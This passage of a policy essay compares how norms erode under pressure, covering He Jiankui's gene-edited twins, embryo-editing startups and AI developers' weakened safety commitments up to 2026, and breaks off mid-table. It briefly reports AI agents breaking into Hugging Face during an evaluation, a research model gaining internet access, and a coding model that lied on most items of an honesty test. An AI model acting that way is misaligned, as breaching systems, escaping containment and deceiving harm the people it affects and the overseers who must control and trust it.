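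- Scientists had resolved the relevant questions of safety and efficacy, weighing risks, benefits and alternatives.
- There was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate.

Clinical use would also need regulatory oversight. The committee judged that no proposed use met these criteria, and it wanted the question reopened regularly as knowledge and opinion changed.

The statement did not explain how to recognise a broad societal consensus. Undark describes a 2020 Pew Research Center survey that either side could cite. Majorities in all 20 countries favoured gene editing to treat a serious condition a baby would have at birth, but majorities in 16 of those countries considered scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

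The committee also had no power to enforce its conditions, and the message from senior scientists soon became less clear. In early 2017, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials of germline editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague". *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) reports that the 2017 committee did not ask for an international ban and relied on national regulation and voluntary self-regulation.

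### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui trained at Rice and Stanford universities in the United States, then returned to China to run a laboratory in Shenzhen and a DNA-sequencing company. He knew about the norm. In January 2017, at a small meeting in California that Doudna had helped organise, he said that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later he applied to a Shenzhen hospital for ethics approval to create gene-edited people.

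The US academies' report had come out between the meeting and the application, and He Jiankui seems to have read it as permission. A scientist who wanted permission could read the words "might be permitted" that way, especially alongside criteria that the report itself called vague. It was still a poor reading, because the safety problems he had described in January remained five weeks later.

The volunteers were couples in which the man had HIV, controlled by drugs, and the woman did not. The team removed the virus from the sperm by sperm washing, an established method, so the father would not infect the child. They then added CRISPR at fertilisation to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. The aim was to protect the child from catching HIV later in life, which people can avoid in other ways. According to Henry Greely's account for Stanford Law School, two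 edited embryos were transferred into the twins' mother in late March or early April 2018, and the twins were born in October.

Two couples attended the first consent meeting, which lasted 50 minutes, and eight eventually enrolled. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* criticises the 23-page consent form for its technical language and for leaving out the risk of edits in the wrong place. The form also omitted a common way for couples affected by HIV to conceive safely, so it would not have met even the US government's 1971 guide, which required researchers to disclose better alternatives. *Lessons Learned From Failures and Success Stories of HIV Breakthroughs* adds that couples received treatment, care and allowances worth $40,000, which may have made the risks easier to overlook.

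Accounts differ on whether any committee reviewed the trial. He Jiankui wrote that the hospital's ethics committee had approved it in March 2017. According to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*, the hospital denied having reviewed the study and said the signatures were forged. Investigators in Guangdong province also concluded that he had forged the papers. *Making sense of it all* reports that they also found his team had sent healthy people to take blood tests in place of the volunteers, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction. Cohen cautions that the authorities released no proof and let no outsiders take part in the inquiry.

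### The people who knew

He Jiankui kept the experiment secret from the public but not from his friends and advisers. Ryan Ferrell, a publicist he hired, listed about 60 people outside the study who knew about or suspected it before the news broke. In Cohen's account, their responses varied widely.

Stephen Quake, He Jiankui's former supervisor at Stanford, said he had discouraged the plan and then urged him to get proper ethical approval. When Quake learned of the pregnancy, he emailed, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised the sequencing company, told He Jiankui that he was putting a child's health at risk for no real medical need. Mello also wrote that he would "rather not be kept in the loop". Steve Lombardi, a business consultant, warned He Jiankui about the ethics but approached investors about a company for "genetic medical tourism". Michael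 Deem, his doctoral supervisor at Rice, sat in on the first consent meeting. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist, tried to talk him out of the plan.

The public found out in November 2018 because a reporter, Antonio Regalado, found documents He Jiankui had posted in a Chinese registry of clinical trials. In 1971, a private objection had been enough to stop Janet Mertz's tumour-virus experiment, but He carried on after several people objected privately. Hurlbut said that people "weren't clear what to do", which is believable because the 2015 statement had not named anyone to tell. That excuse is weaker for the people who congratulated He Jiankui or looked for investors.

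The geneticist George Church said that He Jiankui "had an awful lot of company to be called a 'rogue'". Church was right about the company, although only a small team carried out the experiment. Most of the people Cohen describes accepted the norm for their own work but did not feel responsible for enforcing it on others.

### Prison, and the argument over a moratorium

On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* reports that one colleague got two years and another got a suspended eighteen-month sentence. All three pleaded guilty, according to *Human genome editing*. The court convicted them of practising medicine without a licence. Chinese guidelines already prohibited implanting an edited embryo, but China did not make it a specific criminal offence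 until 2021.

Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously. More than 100 Chinese scientists and scholars signed a statement against it within about a day. Baltimore, who was chairing a second summit in Hong Kong that week, called it "a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community". In *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, Baltimore and Lovell-Badge write that the 2015 statement failed to prevent the experiment but gave the organisers a standard for judging it. The Nuremberg Code similarly gave later critics a standard for judging research.

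They agreed much less about what to do next. The Hong Kong committee repeated that clinical use was irresponsible, but said it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards trials. In March 2019 a group of prominent scientists called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing, while supporting embryo research and somatic treatments. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* lists Eric Lander, Zhang Feng and Emmanuelle Charpentier among them. Lander had served on Baltimore's committee in 2015. The same month, a World Health Organization committee called it irresponsible for anyone to proceed but did not recommend a moratorium, as *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology* notes.

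None of these groups wanted anyone to implant an edited embryo in 2019, but the choice between a moratorium and a pathway to clinical trials still mattered. People who draw up a pathway have largely accepted that trials will happen once the technique is safe enough, while a moratorium leaves more room to decide that they should never happen. A moratorium would also have been clearer to the next scientist looking for permission. The pathway's supporters could reply that the 2015 statement already amounted to a moratorium and had not stopped He Jiankui, so a new one might not stop another determined scientist either.

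The third summit, held in London in 2023, still judged heritable editing "unacceptable at this time". Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is effectively illegal in the United States, because Congress has used its annual spending bills for about a decade to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials of the procedure.

Three children are known to have been born from edited embryos, the twins and one born later to another couple in the same trial. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge had heard of no further attempts when they wrote, but they were reluctant to credit the summit statements for this and acknowledged that nobody can monitor the whole world. He Jiankui wanted recognition and put his trial in a public registry, but a clinic that wanted only paying customers would have good reason to keep quiet. The lack of reported births since then is therefore encouraging but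 not very strong evidence that there have been none.

### The companies

In June 2025, about 100 people met in Berkeley, California, to discuss the future of human reproduction, including ways to engineer healthier and smarter children. By then, several companies were planning to edit embryos or were about to announce that they would. The table draws on reporting by Undark and on WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil*.

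| Company | Stated aim | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio | Preventing disease and enhancing traits such as intelligence | Ran out of money in late 2025 |
| Manhattan Genomics | Preventing disease | Closed by March 2026 after its founders fell out |
| Preventive | Finding out whether editing can safely correct devastating genetic conditions | Still pursuing this in May 2026 |
| Origin Genomics | Correcting disease genes at the earliest stages of life | Testing its technique in September 2026 |

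Preventive, which Harrington co-founded, has the most money. It announced $30 million in funding in October 2025. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his husband, Oliver Mulherin. One of its advisers co-invented prime editing, a newer version of CRISPR that avoids cutting all the way through the DNA.

Cathy Tie co-founded Manhattan Genomics after a relationship with He Jiankui. In an interview carried by Connecticut Public (2025), she promised to work "in the light, with transparency". Her co-founder later told WIRED that they had parted over a separately governed Cayman Islands company of the same name. Tie replied that her co-founder had known about it from the start. Tie then founded Origin Genomics. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin is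 testing its method on cells in New York.

The promise to treat only disease may be hard to keep, because so few couples need embryo editing for that purpose. Most people at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing helps couples whose every embryo would inherit the condition, for example because both parents have two faulty copies of the same gene. In a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, the likely number of births to such couples in the United States was fewer than a dozen a year. The need is greater elsewhere, and thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa may be certain to pass on sickle cell disease, but it isn't clear that investors in California see them as customers.

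Max Berry, co-founder of a company called Nucleostream, told the Berkeley meeting that there was no real benefit in using germline editing against disease. His slide read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, wants to start with the rare couples who have no other option, but would consider offering it to older women with only one or two embryos if it proved safe. Since the usual plan is to inject CRISPR before anyone can test the embryo, that would mean editing some healthy embryos too.

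Companies could also take their work abroad. Berry suggested implanting edited embryos in a foreign country and thought this would "probably" take 12 to 24 months with enough money. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates. Origin Genomics says it will operate only in the United States. But the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* reports that Tie sees state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, as a way around the federal restrictions.

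### Opposition from industry, and new embryo research

The companies face opposition from within the biotechnology industry. In May 2025 the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, its international counterpart and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year worldwide halt to heritable editing. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* considers this significant because the groups represent major companies as well as thousands of scientists. Their members may fear that a scandal over edited babies would set back somatic treatments. The groups estimated that understanding the risks would take "much more than a decade", so by their own estimate the halt would end too soon.

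Patents also help enforce the norm in industry. The Broad Institute, which licenses prime editing and a related method, base editing, told Undark that its licences prohibit any use for human germline modification. A company that wanted to sell embryos edited with these tools would need different terms, at least where the patents apply.

Meanwhile, laboratory research has continued. In 2026 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University reported using base editing, which nicks one strand of DNA instead of cutting both, on human embryos not intended for pregnancy. According to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*, the edited embryos had no large deletions or chromosomal abnormalities. Most were mosaics, though, and embryos stopped developing when the researchers delivered the editor as RNA instead of protein. *Nature* published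 the study in September. In IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026), the study's first author said that important safety questions remained before anyone could consider clinical use.

Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American university laboratories and that the Columbia group may have broken it. If so, the agreement was stricter than the 2015 statement, which encouraged such research. Not every laboratory had followed it, since scientists in Oregon had edited embryos before. The Columbia experiment is better seen as permitted research that makes the forbidden step easier. One of its funders was Genomic Prediction, a company that sells genetic tests for IVF embryos.

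Opinion among scientists may be shifting too. In a 2026 column excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, a journalist reported starting to hear from researchers who privately thought it was time to relax about editing embryos, though most were too timid to say so in public. This evidence is anecdotal. On Bicchieri's account of norms, private doubts like these matter more once colleagues know about them.

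### A breach and a campaign

He Jiankui broke the norm without openly challenging it. He claimed to have ethical approval, and other scientists could condemn him without reconsidering their own views. His prison sentence showed that scientists could be punished for breaking the norm. The companies are instead trying to change what counts as a breach. No court can punish them for funding lawful research or asking Congress to change the law. They can also hire respected scientists as advisers, whereas He Jiankui's supporters mostly kept quiet.

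Arguing for a change is legitimate, and the 2015 statement invited it. The embryologists who wanted to study embryos beyond 14 days also argued for a change, and they obeyed the limit in the meantime. None of the companies has announced a pregnancy. If newer editing methods prove safe over years of testing, relaxing the norm for couples with no alternative could be justified. The talk of moving abroad is harder to defend, because a company that leaves to avoid a rule is no longer trying to persuade the people who made it.

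The companies also tend to discuss safety but not societal consensus, the other half of the summit's test. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) quotes a statement in which Harrington says that editing embryos could become one of the century's most important health technologies "if proven to be safe". He does not mention societal consensus there. Before it closed, Manhattan Genomics was campaigning to revise the clause that stops the FDA from considering trials. Congress has to renew that clause every year. If it lapsed, the FDA could assess whether a proposed trial was safe enough to begin, but the agency would not be responsible for deciding whether society had agreed to it.

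## What has become of AI developers' commitments, 2017 to 2026

Companies that want to edit embryos must persuade Congress to change the main American rule that restrains them, but AI developers wrote most of their own rules and can revise them whenever they like. They have also been under strong pressure to do so, because a company that holds back a model may lose customers and investors to a rival that releases one.

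AI developers publish their promises and most of the revisions, so changes in wording are easy to follow. It is harder to judge whether developers keep their promises, because the relevant tests and decisions happen inside the companies. The table shows where the main promises stood in early December 2026.

| Date | Promise | Pressure it met | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Developers will cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety (Asilomar AI Principles) | Commercial race | Wording kept, but companies now cite rivals as a reason to promise less |
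| 2018 | Google will not build AI for weapons | Military demand, rivalry between states | Dropped in 2025 |
| 2019 | OpenAI will release a risky model in stages | Rival models | Kept in a changed form |
| 2023 | Anthropic will pause if its safeguards fall behind | Rivals, unclear test results | Made conditional in 2026 |
| 2023 | OpenAI will not deploy a model above a set level of risk | Rivals | Made conditional in 2025 |
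| 2024 | Companies will publish safety frameworks and follow them (Seoul commitments) | Product launches | Partly kept |
| 2025 | xAI will not deploy a model that lies too often on a set test | Launch of a coding model | Reinterpreted within a week |
| By 2026 | Anthropic will not allow certain military uses | Pentagon demand | Kept, at the cost of a contract |
| 2026 | Anthropic will publish risk reports and safety goals | Little so far | Kept so far |
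| 2026 | Six companies will adopt internal controls and outside audits (White House Joint Commitment) | None yet | Too early to judge |

### Races, weapons and staged release

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, held an invitation-only meeting on AI at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. The meeting produced 23 voluntary principles, which thousands of people and organisations later signed. One principle asked teams developing AI to cooperate so that nobody cut corners on safety standards. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) criticises many of the principles as vague, and the criticism fits this one. The drafters did not define cutting corners or appoint anyone to check for it, so it is hard to show that a company has broken the principle.

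The principles came under serious pressure after ChatGPT made language models a large business. In March 2023 the institute cited them in an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. No leading developer announced one. The AI companies already had paying customers, unlike the biologists, who had agreed to their moratorium in 1974 before anyone had a product to sell.

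Google's promise was much more specific. In June 2018, after thousands of employees objected to its work on a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, Google said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons. It removed this pledge in February 2025. Two executives justified the removal by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. That may be a good argument for helping democracies arm themselves, but it is not evidence that AI weapons are less harmful than Google had feared, so the change counts as erosion.

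The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that once banned military applications but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

Staged release has lasted better. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its text-generating model GPT-2 but published only a small version, fearing that people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Other researchers had already published a replica, so waiting longer would have achieved little. Lifting the restriction was probably justified, though nine months is a short time to look for misuse.

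Developers still hold back some models they consider dangerous, but the US government now also influences when models are released. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a 2026 model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws, sometimes for less than $50 a run. In June the company publicly released a successor with more safeguards, and the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend the model within days.

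However, staged release limits only public use, and developers increasingly use powerful models inside their own companies first. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after "some period of broad internal use". In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. Staged release therefore doesn't address a growing share of the danger, because a model can do harm before anyone decides whether to release it.

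### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Most of its promises are conditional. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the company must add certain protections before releasing it. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023.

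At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that four more companies had joined later and counted twelve published policies. At least eight of the twenty signatories had therefore not published one by then. The French signatory Mistral still had none when the Future of Life Institute reviewed it in 2026.

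The frameworks also vary a lot in quality. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent. A company that adopted all of its peers' leading practices would score 51 percent, almost triple the median. Companies had copied the idea of a framework from one another without copying the best practices. This only weakly supports the hope that newcomers will adopt a norm they did not create.

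### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its ability to meet the safety requirements. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement about the policy, calls this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect".

Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, grew fourfold. It aimed to set the warning threshold at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose the threshold was 101 units and Anthropic tested a model at 100. The next test, at 400 units, should still catch the problem before the model became dangerous at about 606. Anthropic would then have to stop training unless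 the next level of protection was ready.

Anthropic also wrote in the policy that if rivals' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." It allowed an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

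Anthropic changed many of the details before it changed the main promise. In October 2024 it extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed sixfold margin. These changes had reasonable technical grounds, because the shorter interval had led teams to rush and nobody could measure the margin reliably. Anthropic's (2026) version history also records lapses from that first year. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

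In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May it narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, arguing that few employees could steal a model and that it was more worried about misuse by large numbers of users. The argument may be sound, but the change made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic put it into effect for a model.

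Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the company rewrote it in February 2026, still contained the main promise. The table compares the original with the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Question | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What if safeguards fall behind? | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic promises to delay only in two situations, both of which depend on rivals |
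| Do rivals' models affect the standard? | No, except in an extreme emergency | Yes, because the risk depends on the whole industry |
| Who should meet the strictest requirements? | Anthropic | All leading developers, though Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| What does Anthropic promise regardless of rivals? | To pause, and to run tests on a fixed schedule | To keep its existing protections and publish regular risk reports |

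In April 2026 Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but it would have that freedom without any policy. The July revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept the wording against unilateral commitments, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that revision as current on 2 December.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

The 2026 policy contains three promises about competitors:

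- If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures, and delay until it can.
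- If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The promises to delay concern only "highly capable" models, which in the February text meant roughly models that could fit two years of AI progress into one. They also don't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic would then be neither clearly ahead nor competing only with careful rivals, so neither promise would apply.

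OpenAI had added a similar clause earlier. Under its December 2023 framework, it would not deploy a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to risks from another developer's system. To do so, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

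GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their frameworks that they consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of one release, but it can give every company in the industry a reason to leave a danger in place. Suppose company A releases a model that will help anyone make a weapon. Company B can then argue that a similar model would add almost no danger, since criminals can already use A's. Once B has released its model, A can use the same argument against adding safeguards to its own. Both companies would be right about the effect of acting alone.

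### The companies' reasons and the critics' answer

When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewrite, it said its test results were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial had not settled the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Some of the strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to implement alone, and Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that called the highest standard of security "currently not possible".

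The policy gives competition as the main reason: if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic likewise cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a more revealing reason. The old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Still, a promise that tempts people to misread their own tests could be worse than a weaker one that they report on honestly.

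Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, answers that the problem with the old requirements was that they applied only to Anthropic, not that they were wrong. On this view, companies that write their own rules and judge their own performance will converge on the weakest rules. In July 2024, the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments.

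The critics are right that this was erosion. Anthropic did not cite evidence that the danger was smaller than it had feared. Competition was not new either, since Anthropic had rivals in 2023 and had refused to treat their models as an excuse. It had since learned that governments would not act quickly and that its tests would not settle the argument. Those are reasons to doubt that pausing alone would do much good, but they do not make the models any safer.

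### The July 2026 study

In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) and WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) both covered the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute gathered public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sent each a 35-question survey, which five answered. It organised the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. No company scored above a D+ for its plans to control extremely powerful AI.

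The study found that four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause if a model approached a danger threshold. They were among only five of the nine companies that had published a safety framework. All five had published more detailed frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but some of the most important promises in them had become weaker.

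The count of four is more reliable than the grades because outsiders can check it against the companies' published policies. In Anthropic's case, the texts clearly support it. But the count does not show how often companies broke the promises that remained, and the institute acknowledges that it could not independently verify what companies told it. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt.

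### Whether companies followed their frameworks

Gallagher describes three cases from 2025 and 2026 in which a company released a model despite doubts about whether it had followed its own framework. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a full framework six months after the deadline it had accepted in Seoul. In it, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. But a dishonest model that writes and runs code may be more dangerous than one that only holds conversations.

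In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model that it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against such a model acting on goals of its own. OpenAI said the wording was "ambiguous" and that those safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. The same month, Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think system and pointed to safety evaluations of an older model. Google later said it had done additional evaluations.

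These accounts come from a watchdog that looks for violations, so they provide little evidence of how often companies comply. The International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), written by independent experts, is less critical but also describes the implementation of frameworks as mixed.

Anthropic has also kept some of its commitments. It activated its stricter protections in May 2025 as a precaution, although it was unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold, and it has kept several newer promises. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in August, six months after the first such report. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met a goal for testing its defences against biological misuse in October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic chose these goals to be achievable, and meeting them did not require it to withhold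 a profitable model.

Some of the promises now have legal force. California's SB 53, a law on AI safety, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York has passed a similar law, but the companies still write the frameworks. Shortly before the California law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to satisfy it instead of submitting its more detailed policy. Gallagher calls this document much thinner and says it attaches no binding protections to its risk levels.

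Even a weak legal duty gives outsiders something to enforce. In September 2026, the Midas Project said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on the danger of losing control of a model, and might have broken California's AI safety law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company valued at $730 billion earlier that year.

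### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic kept its limits on military use and lost a Pentagon contract as a result. It already worked with the US military, but it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that the Pentagon then blacklisted the company, and that a federal judge ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August 2026.

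Anthropic refused to remove a limit on its technology under pressure from the government, which might be expected to enforce limits on dangerous technology. That refusal is better evidence of commitment than an untested promise. Around the same time, however, the company gave up its promise to pause training. The difference may be partly that it could refuse a specific use and keep selling to everyone else, while a pause could have threatened its whole business.

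The limits were also fairly narrow. Reports linked Anthropic's technology to an American strike that killed around 120 children. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded to reporters that he did not know how the military had used the model, but maintained that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. If so, Anthropic's rule covered only part of what people fear from AI in war. A company also cannot reliably enforce limits on uses it cannot see.

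### Pauses, delays and resignations

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work in the second half of 2026, though no law required them to. In August OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and said its frontier training now runs without live internet access.

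On 30 November Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei announced these steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He presented them as voluntary and said no incident had prompted the delay. Earlier that month Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report.

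The training delay probably made little difference to the danger. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, at most about 7 percent of a six-week delay. The exact figure is uncertain because it comes from a model of AI progress, but smaller-scale research continued at Anthropic during the delay.

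These pauses still count in the companies' favour, because a company that cared only about speed would not choose to lose six weeks. Anthropic voluntarily delayed training nine months after it dropped its general promise to pause, which shows that a company's conduct can become more cautious even as its written commitments weaken. But both companies were under public scrutiny. The attack on Hugging Face had drawn lawsuits and intense press coverage, and California sued OpenAI two weeks before Anthropic announced its delay. The pauses were also short, and the companies decided for themselves when to end them.

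Both companies have said they would support a broader slowdown, but only under certain conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute, well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, would all have to stop at once under terms that others could verify. Neither company promised to go first. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027.

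Some employees thought the companies were doing far too little. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, then urged staff who put safety first to leave the leading companies.

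The resignations show that some researchers held to a stricter norm than their employers and were willing to give up valuable jobs for it. The resignations also drew public attention to the risks, which may have made it harder for the companies to carry on as before. But people who resign can no longer object from inside when a company decides whether to release a model. If many follow Bengio's advice, the companies may have fewer employees who would insist on keeping a costly promise.

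### The White House Joint Commitment

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after their chief executives met President Trump. Under its main terms, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, companies would monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are, and give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into systems. Outside evaluators would assess the companies, and an independent committee of each board would review reports on internal controls.

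The commitment covers models before release, which the older norm of staged release did not. It also includes outside assessment, which several of the companies' own frameworks lack. However, the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test models before deployment.

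Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. Critics had just gained a reason to distrust self-policing when the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the attack on Hugging Face, and that executives had pushed for faster testing. A board committee might have caught the problem if someone had told it about the warnings, but under the Joint Commitment the company would face no penalty for ignoring such warnings again.

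## What predicts whether a norm survives

Nobody can yet say how long the six companies will keep to the Joint Commitment of September 2026, because they have given up little to keep it so far. The older rules have had more time to fail. Those rules and AI developers' promises together provide seven cases in which circumstances changed in a way the norm's drafters had not planned for.

### The seven cases compared

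*Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation* (Simmons and Jo, 2019) recommends judging an international norm by a combination of what people believe, say and do. This approach also suits research ethics, since American doctors could approve of the Nuremberg Code and still ignore it. The table also takes into account how much of the relevant work each rule covers and which bodies apply it. Its entries describe what happened after the shift.

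| Norm, and the shift it met | Wording | Observance | Reach | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent in medicine; postwar growth of clinical research | Kept, though a looser code followed in 1964 | Poor until funders required review | Narrow at first, because doctors exempted their patients | Almost none before 1953, extensive after 1974 |
| US human-subjects rules; experiments by websites | Kept | Uncertain | Lost for most company experiments | Mostly kept |
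| British animal experiments; bacteriology, then altered mice | Anaesthesia rule kept until 1986, then a broader law | Good on paper, under inspection | Licensing kept, anaesthesia lost for about nine in ten experiments | Grew |
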